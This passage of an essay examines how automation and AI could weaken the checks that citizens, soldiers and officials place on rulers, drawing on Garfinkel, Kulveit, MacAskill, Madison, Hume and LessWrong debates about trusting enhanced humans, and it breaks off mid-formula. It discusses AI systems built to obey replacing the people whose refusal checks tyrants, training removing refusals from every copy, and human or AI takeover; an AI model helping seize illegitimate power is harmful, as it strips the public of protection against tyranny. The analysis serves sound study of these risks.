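Oil revenue replaces taxes, but an oil state still needs people to guard its palaces and run its ministries. In a 2021 essay, "Is Democracy a Fad?", the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that automation could reduce the need for people much further. Democracy became common only in the last two centuries. If it spread partly because industrial economies made ordinary people's work and cooperation valuable, it may retreat once machines can do that work more cheaply. People without jobs cannot strike, and rulers with automated police have less to fear from a revolt.

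*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops this into a general account of why states serve their citizens. Elections are the visible reason, but Kulveit and colleagues think the state's need for people may matter even more. That need is easy to overlook because every state so far has had it.

| What states have needed | How the need has protected people | What AI could change |
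|---|---|---|
| Taxes | Governments gain from educated, productive citizens, who can demand a say in return | Most revenue comes from AI companies' profits |
| Workers and officials | Officials use their own judgement when they apply the law | AI systems draft the rules and carry them out |
| Soldiers and police | They can refuse orders or let a government fall | Automated forces and surveillance stop unrest early |

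In this account, the public can lose its influence without anyone plotting against it. A government replaces its clerks because software is cheaper, and its soldiers because a rival is automating too. People may go on voting, but the government loses less each year by ignoring them. Sharing out the profits of AI could make the problem worse, because citizens would then rely for their income on a state that no longer depended on them.

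In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) use the comparison with rentier states to argue for a tax on AI use. The tax could replace revenue that governments lose when people lose their jobs, but it could also turn those governments into rentier states that depend on AI revenue. The proposed tax falls on consumers' use of AI, so the government would still need people to have money to spend. But if people got that money from the government, it would mostly be taxing its own payments.

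The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that a ruler who needs people will treat them well. Kulveit and colleagues cite mass education as a benefit of the state's dependence on its citizens. But the political scientist Agustina Paglayan found that governments in Europe and Latin America often expanded primary schooling after civil wars, largely to teach obedience. Need can also lead to forced labour. Leopold's agents in the Congo took hostages to get workers. After the Black Death made workers scarce in the fourteenth century, serfdom faded in England, where peasants could more easily leave for better terms, but landlords in much of Eastern Europe tightened it over the following centuries.

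Automation would therefore remove a reason to enslave people as well as a reason to please them. A selfish ruler with enough machines might ignore his subjects. That could improve a slave's life, but it would be a disaster for anyone who relied on the ruler for food or lived on land he wanted for something else.

### The many hands

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, focuses more on deliberate seizures of power. Every dictator so far has needed supporters to fight for him and run his government, and they could desert him. AI systems built to be loyal could take their place. Myerson's captains would not fight for a leader who could cheat them afterwards, but a machine built to obey would not need protection against being cheated.

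In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that autocrats are limited by their need for people to carry out their orders, because many people will refuse to do some things. Automated weapons and surveillance could remove that limit. Amodei includes AI companies among those who might misuse such power.

Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, which sets out how the AI model should think and behave, makes a similar point. It says that people who seized power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials, and that replacing them with AI could remove an important check. It therefore asks Claude to think of itself as one of the many whose cooperation is needed and to refuse to help, even if Anthropic asks. The document states what Anthropic wants and does not establish that Claude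 would refuse under pressure.

A plot is harder to keep secret when it needs more people. If each participant has an independent 2% chance of exposing it, a plot that needs 100 people stays secret only about 13% of the time, while one that needs ten stays secret about 82% of the time. In practice people's choices are not independent, since a soldier is more likely to obey if those beside him do, so needing many people protects against plots less than these figures suggest.

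A hundred copies of one AI model would be even less independent. If they all make the same choice and the model has a 2% chance of refusing, the plot goes ahead 98% of the time. If developers could make refusal reliable, this uniformity would help, because a plotter could not find a more willing copy. But whoever controls the training could remove the refusal from every copy at once, which no tyrant has been able to do to an army.

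### How far states still need people

Armies have automated some of their most dangerous work but still need soldiers. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade reported that it had captured Russian troops using only drones and ground robots. Yet Ukraine was so short of soldiers that it had lowered its minimum conscription age the year before. Russia was recruiting around 30,000 men a month, with signing bonuses that in many regions exceeded a year's average pay. It could afford the bonuses partly because it sells oil and gas, the kind of income that rentier states rely on.

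Civil services can shrink for reasons that have little to do with automation. The American federal government cut its civilian workforce by about a tenth in 2025, mainly by dismissing people or encouraging them to resign. Software may let the government manage without these workers, but the cuts alone are not evidence of that.

The check on a ruler can weaken before his government has automated everything. If 50 drone operators can do what 5,000 riot police did, he can choose the 50 most loyal and pay them extremely well. Kulveit and colleagues tend to describe a slow loss of influence across a whole society, but in the security forces the loss could come quite suddenly, once the ruler needs fewer people than he can be sure of.

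### Reasons to expect better

Institutions and habits may outlast the need that produced them. Norwegian diplomats kept parking legally in New York when nobody could fine them, and Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. But these habits depend on people. A constitution works partly because judges, clerks and police officers expect one another to follow it. If machines replace those people, their habits will be lost unless somebody builds the same restraint into the machines.

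A ruler with automated forces may also depend on whoever supplies them. He would need chips, electricity and engineers, and the owners of data centres could cut him off. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, which would preserve some of this dependence. Oil states depended on foreign companies in a similar way until their governments nationalised the oil. A ruler whose machines could run and repair themselves might likewise take over his suppliers. Until then, the suppliers would be a very small winning coalition, which he could satisfy with private goods without protecting anyone else.

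The most hopeful objection is that a very rich ruler could be generous at almost no cost. In the earlier linear example, giving everyone 2.5 units of benefit took the whole budget. If machines made the budget a hundred times larger, the same benefit would take 1% of it. A ruler who cared only slightly about other people might pay that, but he would have to care at least a little, and he could stop paying at any time.

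The rich Gulf monarchies give their citizens free health care, subsidised housing and well-paid government jobs. But in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners. Many have worked long hours in dangerous heat for low pay, and for years could not change jobs without their employer's permission. The rulers could easily have afforded to treat them better. They needed migrants to build their cities, but could deport any one of them and hire another.

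## What to assume when character cannot be known

People who design a government rarely know who will run it in fifty years, and they may misjudge even the rulers they know well. Writers in one tradition argue that a government therefore shouldn't depend on its rulers' goodness. Han Fei, David Hume, James Madison and Lord Acton are among the best known, but their claims differed, and Han Fei left his monarch unchecked.

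### Laws for average rulers

Han Fei (d. 233 BC) was one of the Chinese thinkers, later called Legalists, who wanted the state to run on laws, rewards and punishments. They opposed the Confucians, whose ideal was "government through virtue", in the words of Washington State University's *Han Fei-tzu (d. 233 BCE)* (2016).

Han Fei designed his system for mediocre rulers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legalism in Chinese Philosophy* explains. In chapter 40 of the *Han Feizi*, he writes that great sages and monstrous tyrants each appear once in a thousand generations. He argues that a state that relies on sages will have a thousand generations of disorder for every one of order, and he compares waiting for a sage to telling a starving man to wait for fine grain and meat. If the state has sound laws, he expects a thousand generations of order, with disorder only when a tyrant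 comes along.

Han Fei thought honest officials were scarce too, estimating that no more than ten honest men were available for hundreds of posts. He therefore advised rulers to have each official propose what he would do, then reward or punish him according to whether he did it. He also told rulers not to promote their favourites or trust their own judgement. The historian Angus Graham remarked that such a ruler "has no functions which could not be performed by an elementary computer".

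But nobody in this system can stop a ruler who ignores the advice. Han Fei believed that divided authority leads to conflict, so he left the final decision, and all rewards and punishments, to one man. His laws protect the state from selfish officials and from a ruler of ordinary ability, but not from a tyrant. He accepted tyrants as a rare misfortune, though he had not counted how rare they were. The king of Qin, who admired Han Fei's writings, conquered the rest of China in 221 BC, and his dynasty collapsed about fifteen years later, after the violent reign of his son.

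### Hume's knave

Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), repeats political writers' maxim that anyone designing a constitution should assume that every man is a knave who acts only from private interest. Otherwise people's freedom depends on their rulers' goodwill, which he considers no security at all. He admits that it seems strange "that a maxim should be true in politics, which is false in fact".

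David Hume gives two reasons why the maxim that every man must be supposed a knave can be true in politics though false in fact. First, concern for honour normally restrains people, but a man who does wrong for his party can count on its approval and soon learns to ignore everyone else. Second, an assembly decides by majority, so if 51 of its 100 members are self-interested and 49 are honest, it may vote exactly as it would with no honest members.

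The knave principle is a rule for designing institutions and does not describe how most people behave. A bank can require two employees to open the vault without any evidence that its staff are thieves. Similarly, evidence that most people return lost wallets does not refute the principle.

Hume's two reasons apply to groups, however. A king who rules alone has no colleagues to outvote him when he means well. Hume sees that a single ruler is a different problem, because kings may differ so much in ambition and ability that no fixed amount of royal power is right for all of them. The case for treating a lone ruler as a knave has to rest on something else, such as the harm he could do if wrongly trusted.

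Hume's main example also assumes that some politicians are honest. The House of Commons controlled taxation and could have taken over the whole government. Hume thought it held back because the king could offer its members well-paid offices, which made many of them loyal to him. But the king also needed the help of "the honest and disinterested part of the house".

### Madison's rivals

In *The Federalist 10* (1787), another of his essays supporting the American constitution, Madison discusses factions, groups whose shared passion or interest conflicts with other people's rights or the common good. The law forbids a man to judge his own case because his interest would bias him, yet creditors and debtors do just that when they vote on a law about debts. Wise leaders can't be relied on to settle such conflicts, since "Enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm". Madison thought free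 people would always form factions, so he looked for ways to limit the damage. He argued that an unjust majority is harder to assemble in a large country with many competing interests. This argument is mainly about protecting minorities from majorities, and it offers less help against a single ruler.

In *The Federalist 48* (1788), Madison argues that written limits, which he calls "parchment barriers", do not stop officials from exceeding their powers. Virginia's constitution required the legislature, executive and courts to be separate. But judges and the executive depended on the legislature for their pay, and the legislature took over decisions that belonged to them. In Pennsylvania, an official council found that the legislature had violated the right to trial by jury and changed judges' salaries that the constitution had fixed.

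Madison sets out his remedy in *The Federalist No. 51* (1788), which most historians attribute to him, though Alexander Hamilton also claimed it. Each branch of government should have little say in appointing the members of the others or setting their pay. Each also needs legal powers to resist the others, and its members need personal reasons to use them. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition", Madison writes, and a man's own interest must be tied to the rights of his office.

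Suppose a president starts jailing people without trial. Judges who allow it lose some of their own authority, so even a vain judge who cares nothing for the prisoners has a reason to order their release. He can do so safely if the president can't dismiss him, and the order will do some good if the jailers obey it.

Setting ambition against ambition works only if the rivals are of comparable strength. Suppose legislators value keeping their powers at 100 and lose 20 by fighting the president, whether they win or not. They gain by resisting if their chance of winning is above one in five. If the president commands a loyal army and their chance is one in twenty, they would gain 5 on average and still lose 20, so ambitious legislators would do better to join him. Madison knew that the branches would not be equally strong, so he wanted to split the legislature, which he thought the most powerful,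 into two houses and to strengthen the executive.

James Madison did not foresee how far political parties would weaken the link between a politician's interest and his office. The legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in 2006 that American legislators compete with the president mainly when the president belongs to the other party. A legislator from the president's party may gain more from the president's success than from defending the legislature.

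### Acton's presumption

The English historian Lord Acton wrote his famous sentence about power in an April 1887 letter to Mandell Creighton, a historian of the popes. In the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*, he objects that Creighton judges popes and kings more gently than other men and presumes that they did no wrong. Acton would instead presume wrongdoing, and more strongly the more power a ruler had. He thinks historians must at least condemn the powerful, because courts seldom punish them.

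Acton's advice is for people judging past rulers, and unlike Hume he defends it with claims of fact. He writes that "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely", and that great men are almost always bad men even before authority has corrupted them. He thus claims both that bad men tend to gain power and that power makes people worse, though the experimental evidence for the second claim is mixed. Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013) cites an opposing view from the economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Philip Pettit, who accept that power may corrupt but think the responsibility of office may also ennoble. Acton had called a similar idea, that "the office sanctifies the holder of it", the worst of heresies.

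If Acton's factual claims turned out to be exaggerated, his presumption would lose much of its support, but the knave principle would still hold, because a small chance of a terrible ruler can be enough to justify it.

### What a mistake costs

The reasoning is easiest to see with invented numbers. An unchecked good ruler is worth +10 to the country and an unchecked bad one −1,000. Checks slow the good ruler down, so he is worth +8, but they hold the bad one to −20. If the chance of a bad ruler is *p*, the average results are:

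- without checks: 10(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* = 10 − 1,010*p*
- with checks: 8(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 8 − 28*p*

Removing the checks gives a better average outcome only if 982*p* is less than 2, so *p*, the chance of a bad ruler, must be below about 0.2%, or one in 491. At a 1% chance, the country averages about −0.1 without checks and +7.7 with them.

Hardly any evidence about a ruler could justify putting the chance that he is bad as low as one in 491. In an earlier example, a ruler who gave up power he could safely have kept raised an observer's confidence in him from 50% to about 97%. If the remaining 3% is the chance that he would do this much harm, it is about fifteen times too high. The chance of a bad ruler must also include the chance that a good ruler turns bad in office. Historical counts of good and bad autocrats are too imprecise to give the true figure, but they give no reason to think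 it is as low as one in 491.

On the same scale, if Han Fei's average rulers were worth +8 each, one tyrant would cancel out the good done by 125 of them.

The threshold depends on how much the checks cost under a good ruler and how much harm they prevent under a bad one.

| Assumption | Cost of checks under a good ruler | Harm prevented under a bad ruler | Removing checks pays if the chance of a bad ruler is below |
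|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 2 | 980 | 0.2% |
| The worst a bad ruler can do is −100 | 2 | 80 | 2.4% |
| Checks fail against half of bad rulers | 2 | 490 | 0.4% |
| A 10% chance of an emergency in which checks cost a further 500 | 52 | 980 | 5.0% |

Checks that never restrain a bad ruler are worthless. In every other case considered here, someone would have to be at least 95% sure that a ruler is good before removing the checks on him.

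### When the worst case misleads

Brennan and the economist James Buchanan gave the modern defence of the knave principle in *The Reason of Rules* (1985). Its chapter *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis* compares constitutions by assuming that everyone is *Homo economicus*, the self-interested person of economic theory. They argue in part that the harm rulers do rises faster than their selfishness. As The Freeman's *Is Every Man a Knave?* summarises it, even a few knavish acts can do so much damage that rules should aim first to stop the worst men.

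Suppose half of all rulers score 0 for selfishness and half score 10, and that harm is the square of the score. The average harm is 50. Someone who planned for a ruler of average selfishness, 5, would expect harm of only 25 and leave the country badly protected. Someone who assumed that every ruler scored 10 would expect 100, twice the true average, and might accept checks that do more harm than they prevent. The argument therefore supports planning for a ruler who is worse than average, with a score of about 7 in this case, but not supposing every man a knave. *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Choice* argues that this "increasing costs" argument and the other existing defences of the self-interest assumption all fail. The calculation with *p* does not need that assumption, since it allows most rulers to be good.

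Planning for the worst case is also unhelpful when both options could end in disaster. Too few checks on a ruler can lead to tyranny, but a government that cannot act during an invasion or an epidemic may be equally disastrous. In the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, any single member of parliament could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. Only one parliament passed laws under Augustus III, who reigned from 1733 to 1763. The veto protected the nobles from their king, but by then their neighbours were much more dangerous than he was. Foreign powers bribed members to use the veto, and between 1772 and 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria divided up the whole country.

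### Why checks need decent people

About three centuries before Han Fei, Confucius objected to government by punishment. According to the *Analects*, a collection of his sayings, people governed by regulations and punishments will avoid getting caught but have no sense of shame, while people led by virtue will correct themselves. Xunzi, a Confucian who is said to have taught Han Fei, added that good laws cannot produce order without good people to apply them.

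Han Fei could answer that this leaves the state waiting for people who may never come. But his own system also needs honest people to compare officials' results with their promises. Madison's system needs them too, because a judge with a secure salary can still sell his verdicts.

In *Federalist, no. 55* (1788), Madison writes that human depravity calls for some distrust, but that other human qualities deserve some confidence, and that republics depend on these qualities more than any other form of government does. He told Virginia's ratifying convention in June 1788 that if the people have no virtue, "No theoretical checks—no form of Government, can render us secure". He did not expect "sublime virtue" from politicians, but he relied on voters to have enough virtue and intelligence to choose decent ones. Voters, rather than the designers of the constitution, therefore have to judge character.

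In *The Federalist 57* (1788), Madison relied on both character and institutional incentives. He expected that members of the House of Representatives would generally have good qualities, because voters had picked them, and would feel grateful to the voters and proud of a system that honoured them. They would also have to live under the laws they passed. But he thought all this "very insufficient" without frequent elections, held before the use of power wore away the feelings that members brought into office.

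President Yoon Suk Yeol tested both kinds of protection in South Korea on 3 December 2024, when he declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Within hours, 190 of the 300 members voted to cancel the decree, some after climbing the fence to get in. Most of the 190 belonged to the opposition and were defending their own power, as Madison would have hoped, but 18 came from Yoon's party. Many soldiers were slow to follow orders, and the court that later removed Yoon from office partly credited their passivity for the decree's quick end. Some soldiers may have been afraid of prosecution rather than loyal to democracy, so even their slowness is uncertain evidence of character. The episode does show that the check depended on people at several points who could have chosen to go along with Yoon.

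### When rules for knaves make people worse

If checks need decent people, rules that treat everyone as a knave could destroy the decency they rely on. In "A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues" (1997), the economist Bruno Frey argued that laws based on distrust of citizens weaken their willingness to do the right thing unprompted. In Switzerland, people evaded less tax in the cantons that let them vote directly on more issues. This is ambiguous evidence about rulers, because letting citizens vote directly shows trust in them but also puts a strict check on politicians.

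Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee found a clearer case in a Swiss village that was a possible site for nuclear waste. About 51% of residents said they would accept the waste. When the researchers asked again with an offer of money, only about 25% said they would.

The best-known experiment took place in ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) had six of the centres introduce a fine of ten shekels, then about $3, for parents who were more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents nearly doubled over the following weeks. When the centres dropped the fine about three months later, lateness stayed high.

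One explanation Gneezy and Rustichini suggested is that parents had not known what would happen if they were often late, and learned from the fine that the consequence was not very serious. On that explanation, the parents' values never changed, though many people conclude that the fine replaced guilt with a price. The fine was also tiny, and one of 500 shekels would surely have made most parents arrive on time again.

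The economist Samuel Bowles collects many similar cases in *The Moral Economy* (2016). In 2001, Boston's fire department capped its previously unlimited sick leave at 15 days a year, and the number of firefighters who called in sick over Christmas and New Year rose tenfold. Bowles thinks incentives backfire mainly when they signal distrust or suggest that selfishness is normal. Ireland's tax on plastic bags, which followed a public campaign about litter, cut their use by more than 90% and seems to have strengthened people's disapproval of them.

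Later research suggests that the effect is real but often small. In a 2006 experiment by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, one person chose how many points to give up for another's benefit, and the other person could first set a minimum. Most people gave less when a minimum was set. Anthony Ziegelmeyer and colleagues repeated the experiment four times with 476 participants and published the results in 2012. Control again made some people less generous, but the loss was usually smaller than the gain from the minimum. Blood donation has long been a standard example of a gift that payment might discourage, but a 2013 review found that 18 of 19 kinds of reward tested in the field increased donations.

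Experiments with officials show that monitoring can reduce waste or increase it. Benjamin Olken told Indonesian villages that the government would certainly audit their road projects, when the usual chance was about 4%, and missing spending fell by eight percentage points. In Pakistan, Oriana Bandiera and colleagues gave procurement officers more freedom from the people who monitored them, and the prices they paid fell by 9% with no loss of quality. Prices fell more where the monitors tended to delay approvals. So a check can do harm without changing anybody's motives, because the person operating it does the job badly.

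None of these studies tested heads of government. For them, crowding out would have to be very large to outweigh the value of checks. If 5% of unchecked rulers are bad, the original figures give the country an average of −40.5 without checks. Even if checks turned every ruler bad, the average would be −20, which is still better.

Crowding out does more damage if the checks sometimes fail, because a country that relies entirely on checks may then have neither working checks nor virtuous rulers. Suppose the checks fail against one bad ruler in twenty, so that the average outcome under a bad ruler is −69. If 5% of rulers are bad, the country averages about +4. If living under suspicion has raised that share to 20%, it averages about −7.

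### Designing for both

If both sides are partly right, the strictest checks should apply to the few acts that could do enormous or permanent harm, such as jailing opponents, cancelling elections or turning the army on the public. Auditing every small purchase prevents much less harm and may drive good officials away. When a rule applies to everyone in a position, nobody has reason to feel accused by it. A judge who must withdraw from her brother's trial, for example, is following a rule that binds every other judge.

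Pettit proposed in *Republicanism* (1997) that institutions should first select suitable people, then support those who already mean well, and reserve harsh penalties for the few who don't respond. This is sensible for tax inspectors or mayors, whose first offence a country can survive. It is too slow for a general who might seize power, because nobody may be able to punish him afterwards. Checks on him have to be in place beforehand, however honest he seems.

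Selection matters at least as much for the people who check the ruler as for the ruler himself. A constitution can survive a bad president if enough judges, officers and election officials are honest, but if they have all become corrupt, an honest president gives little protection after he leaves office.

Emergencies need a separate arrangement, because that is when checks on a good ruler do the most harm. The Roman Republic let a consul, on the Senate's advice, appoint a dictator in a crisis. The dictator held sweeping powers for at most six months, and for about three hundred years dictators gave them up. The limit stopped working in the first century BC, when Sulla and then Julius Caesar took the office with armies that nobody in Rome could match.

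## Judging an enhanced human who would need no one

Caesar's power depended on soldiers who could desert him, whereas an enhanced human's advantage would be in his own brain. Nobody has made such a person yet, but some rich and influential people would like to.

### Who wants smarter humans

In a ranking copied into *All of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, Yudkowsky names his three most important projects: to stop anyone from creating superintelligent AI in the near future, to raise the intelligence of living adults, and to "build superbabies", children whose genes make them exceptionally clever. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares argue that today's researchers are not clever enough to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make a very capable AI want what its makers intended. They think people one or two steps beyond Einstein might manage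 it, given years or decades.

The mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen reached a similar view after seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work. According to Mother Jones (2026), he decided that neither he nor anyone else was smart enough to solve the problem. In late 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to advocate editing human embryos. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase are among the backers of Preventive, an embryo-editing company that started in 2025 with $30 million. The company says it aims only to prevent disease.

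These ambitions are far ahead of the technology. Benson-Tilsen has in mind a gain of 30 to 50 IQ points, but Mother Jones cites a 2019 calculation that choosing the best of five embryos would raise a child's IQ by an average of 2.5 points. Every developed country also prohibits or tightly restricts editing embryos to make babies.

Trust matters more here than in most jobs because the enhanced people would be working on the alignment problem. Ordinary researchers would have less need of them if they could check a solution themselves, so they would have to take some of the work on trust. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, one bad design could kill everybody. An enhanced researcher who wanted power could also build an AI that obeyed only him.

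### What "pre-aligned" covers

Yudkowsky and Soares say that humans come "pre-aligned" in a way that AI systems don't. A modestly enhanced person would have much the same brain architecture and emotions as anyone else, and they say the smartest humans share the basic prosocial motives of the rest of us. They therefore don't expect a major "human alignment" problem.

This is plausible as a comparison with AI, because people know roughly what other people want but have no such familiarity with a new artificial mind. But sharing a brain architecture with other humans only puts an enhanced person somewhere in the human range, and that range includes people like Leopold and Mobutu, who did terrible things once nobody could stop them.

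Yudkowsky and Soares don't rely on human nature alone. They think the remaining problems are tractable if the candidates start out visibly altruistic, are enhanced slowly, and work in a well-designed institution with well-designed incentives. They also call it "entirely reasonable" to worry about a power grab.

Requiring a well-designed institution adds a safeguard that rather changes the claim, because the candidates would not need good incentives if their kindness were enough. The institution also makes their kindness harder to verify, since a selfish candidate who wanted the job would also be visibly altruistic. Slow enhancement helps only if somebody is watching for trouble and can still stop the process. So two of the three conditions depend on other people keeping some power over the candidates, and the third, visible altruism, is the sort of evidence that left the observer at 51%.

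### Kind because they have to be

The most direct challenge to this trust came from a commenter writing as Ebenezer Dukakis in the 2025 LessWrong discussion of "How to Make Superbabies", an essay on raising intelligence through genetics. He pointed out that AI researchers do not take good behaviour by a confined AI as strong evidence that it is friendly, because the real test is what it does with a lot of power and little accountability. He suggested that the same might be true of humans, and that people are nice when they are powerless because they have to be. Most people have never held unaccountable power, so their apparent kindness may not show how they would use it.

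Dukakis also thought history gave reason to expect that an enhanced human would treat others badly. Humans have driven many other species to extinction and have often treated peoples with weaker technology appallingly. Many of the worst rulers believed they were superior to their victims, and an enhanced person would have better grounds for believing it.

The argument from powerlessness shows only that ordinary kindness is weak evidence of how someone would act with power. The kindness may still be real. Some of it clearly persists without a threat of punishment, since people report lost wallets and tell the truth about private dice rolls when lying would earn them money. But these people had less to gain than a ruler would, and they grew up among others who could punish them.

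Other commenters were more hopeful. One noted that people with IQs above 160 do not regard people with IQs below 100 as morally worthless. But very clever people live under the same laws as everyone else and depend on others for food and company, so their tolerance is ambiguous in the same way. Another, Harry Lee-Jones, argued that people exploit one another because resources are scarce, and that smarter people would produce more and so have less reason to exploit anybody. Meat is an awkward case for this argument, because people in rich countries have more alternatives to it than people in poor ones but eat far more of it.

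### Benson-Tilsen's replies

Benson-Tilsen replied to Dukakis in the same discussion that the comparison with AI was misleading because humans can't improve themselves without limit. Their skulls have a fixed size, nobody can run them as software, and they need care in childhood and a culture that they learn largely from other people in person. They also feel fear, love, empathy and guilt.

He added that about 99% of people are kind or at least harmless, even when they could choose to do harm. The figure was a guess, and he said he was waving his hands "vigorously" as he gave it. Another participant could accept 90% at most, and expected at least 20% of Americans to support efforts to harm him or people he cared about.

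Whether 99% is too high depends on what counts as harm. Many leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' experiment took money from their followers, but someone who takes a few francs from a fellow student might never hurt anyone badly. No experiment has measured how many people would hurt someone badly.

Even if the 99% figure is right, it is too low for unchecked power. It leaves a 1% chance of a harmful person, about five times the one-in-491 limit calculated from invented figures for the effects of a good and a bad ruler. If 50 people are enhanced and each has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one will be is about 39%. Whether that would be worse than a 1% chance with a single person depends on whether the other 49 could stop him.

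Benson-Tilsen also replied that one person can't do much alone. Somebody ambitious with an IQ of 160 may become a big figure in business, he wrote, but nobody with an IQ of 195 will sit in a room for ten years and then kill everyone with a speech on the internet. Dukakis answered that enhanced people might find and befriend one another. He expected them to cause ordinary human problems with more brainpower behind them, not exotic ones.

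Benson-Tilsen has the stronger argument as long as an enhanced person needs employees, soldiers or voters. Clever people are not usually in charge, and no dictator has needed to be a genius. His reply is much weaker if the person also controls machines that can do the work of employees and soldiers. He agreed that the risk deserved attention but did not consider it a reason to hold back.

### His own list of dangers

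Later in 2025, Benson-Tilsen wrote out the case against his own project in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. He presents arguments that human intelligence amplification (HIA) could make a catastrophe from AI more likely. He says he doesn't believe many of them as stated, but some give him real pause. Several apply to trusting enhanced people with anything important.

One concern is that society would be worse at regulating enhanced people. Parents and schools know how to pass on values to ordinary children, investigators know how ordinary people lie, and courts can usually carry out a punishment. These methods might work less well on somebody far outside the normal range. He adds that enhanced people might judge society so badly run that it needed a reckless shake-up.

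Another danger is that, if most people disapproved of enhancement, the parents who chose it anyway might be unusually overconfident or unscrupulous and might raise their children to be the same. This kind of selection would happen a generation early, among people who never sought power themselves. Persecution could also make the children antisocial, whatever their parents were like.

He also worries that the first large group of enhanced people would become a close community. They might share the same mistakes and do less to correct one another, while everyone else trusted them too much. He worries too that they might be more capable without being wiser, like a three-year-old who suddenly gets an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control.

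His definition of intelligence leaves out kindness, and he notes that hard-to-measure traits are hard to increase. An IQ test takes an afternoon, while even the large studies of wallets and dice rolls provided little evidence about any one person's honesty. Enhancement would therefore probably raise intelligence first and leave kindness mostly unchanged.

Benson-Tilsen differs from Yudkowsky and Soares over who should have access. He assumes anyone could use the technology, because he thinks restricting it to good people would be largely infeasible and ethically fraught. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, from November 2025, he argues that if only a few people had it, they might escape society's rules or start behaving badly because they could. He thinks universal access would also strengthen the decent majority, who could then go on restraining the rest.

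Yudkowsky and Soares would choose carefully whom to enhance, while Benson-Tilsen would rely on enhancing many people. His safeguard fits what is known about judging character because it doesn't require anyone to do so. But it would take time to work, since even if every parent could afford enhancement from the first day, some children would grow up years before the others. During those years, they would be the privileged few he warns about.

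### Power without politics

In an older LessWrong thread, *Do alignment concerns extend to powerful non-AI agents?*, participants discussed what would happen if a human rather than an AI gained nearly godlike abilities. One used selectorate theory to argue that nobody can keep power without becoming more corrupt, because a ruler must keep giving private goods to his winning coalition. Another replied that "power" can mean either the ability to do whatever one wants or skill at balancing other people's interests to stay nominally on top. Real rulers usually have a mixture of the two. The first participant conceded that politics might corrupt some people whom superintelligence would not.

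*Three Notions of Power* similarly distinguishes having bargaining power from getting what one wants. Its example of the latter is Benjamin Jesty, an eighteenth-century English farmer who, without commanding anyone or having to pay anyone off, protected his family from smallpox by infecting them with cowpox.

If the thread is right, some of the worst evidence about rulers doesn't apply to a mind that has no need of politics. Such a mind would not have to rob peasants to pay generals, or betray a patron to get the job. But selectorate theory implies only that a mind with a winning coalition of zero could spend everything as it liked. Politics also does rulers some good, which a mind with no need to bargain would lose. A president who has to keep a large coalition happy hears about his mistakes, because the people who suffer from them can remove him.

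Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher in the same thread, thought that what people did with great power would depend on their preferences in the new situation and how sanely they could behave in it. He liked to think of himself as a nice person whom the world should be glad to empower, and expected that if he had such power, he would quickly pass most of it on to others.

Christiano's point about sanity is that a kind person who suddenly had no equals might make disastrous decisions without becoming any less kind. Mao may have been an example on a smaller scale. Christiano's forecast about himself is weaker evidence, because many of the leaders Bendahan and colleagues studied condemned selfishness and then acted selfishly. But it is better evidence than a general promise to be good, because he predicted something that other people could observe.

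### Who would take power, and whether safety would soften them

Some people would receive such power and others would seize it. Tom Davidson considers the second group in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. He mainly asks whether a person who used AI to take over the world would be worse than an AI that did so, and he leans towards thinking the person would be.

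Part of his reasoning is about selection. Only someone willing to take over would do it, and such people are more likely than the average human to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous, so the average human is the wrong person to imagine. If 2% of people were dangerous in this way, and 20% of them would seize power given the chance, compared with 1% of everyone else, then 29% of those who seized power would be dangerous.

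The other 71% would not necessarily be safe. Davidson thinks that whether someone seizes power depends more on their respect for law and other people's freedom than on their long-term goals. Some of those who took over would therefore have admirable aims and no scruples about how to achieve them. A person whom an institution chose for enhancement would not have been selected by seizing power, but if candidates had to compete for the place, some of the people willing to seize power would apply.

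Davidson also gives a reason for hope. Bad people often do harm because they gain from it, and a world leader with amazing technology and no rivals would have less to gain, so he might behave better once he was secure. This fits the evidence that fear makes some rulers cruel. The argument doesn't apply to sadism or revenge, which Davidson also mentions, because someone who enjoys cruelty doesn't need to gain anything else from it.

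Readers argued about this in the comments on the LessWrong version, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One said that conquerors have usually had practical reasons for getting on with at least some people. Hitler protected his inner circle because he needed it, while he murdered millions of others. No human being has ever needed no one, so history can't show that such a person would let the rest of us live.

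Another commenter replied that once people have enough to eat, most of what they want involves other people. They want love, or admiration, or to see somebody cower, and they can't have any of these if everyone else is dead. The first commenter doubted that this would help much, since a ruler who wants people around may be content to terrify them, and might find artificial companions more amusing than humans.

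If the wish for company is real, a ruler who needed nobody's labour would still need people for company. His conduct would depend on the kind of company he liked. Any ruler can extract flattery, but one who wanted sincere affection would face the dictator's dilemma, because he could trust people's praise only if they were free to withhold it. He would therefore have a selfish reason to leave them some freedom, which a ruler who preferred to be feared would lack.

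The same commenter used a common economic model in which each doubling of a person's wealth adds the same amount to his satisfaction. Extra wealth then matters less and less but never stops mattering. Suppose a ruler with total resources *R* keeps *x*, and gives his subjects' satisfaction a weight *w* compared with his own. He chooses *x* to make this as large as possible:

ln(*x*) + *w* × ln(*R* − *x*)

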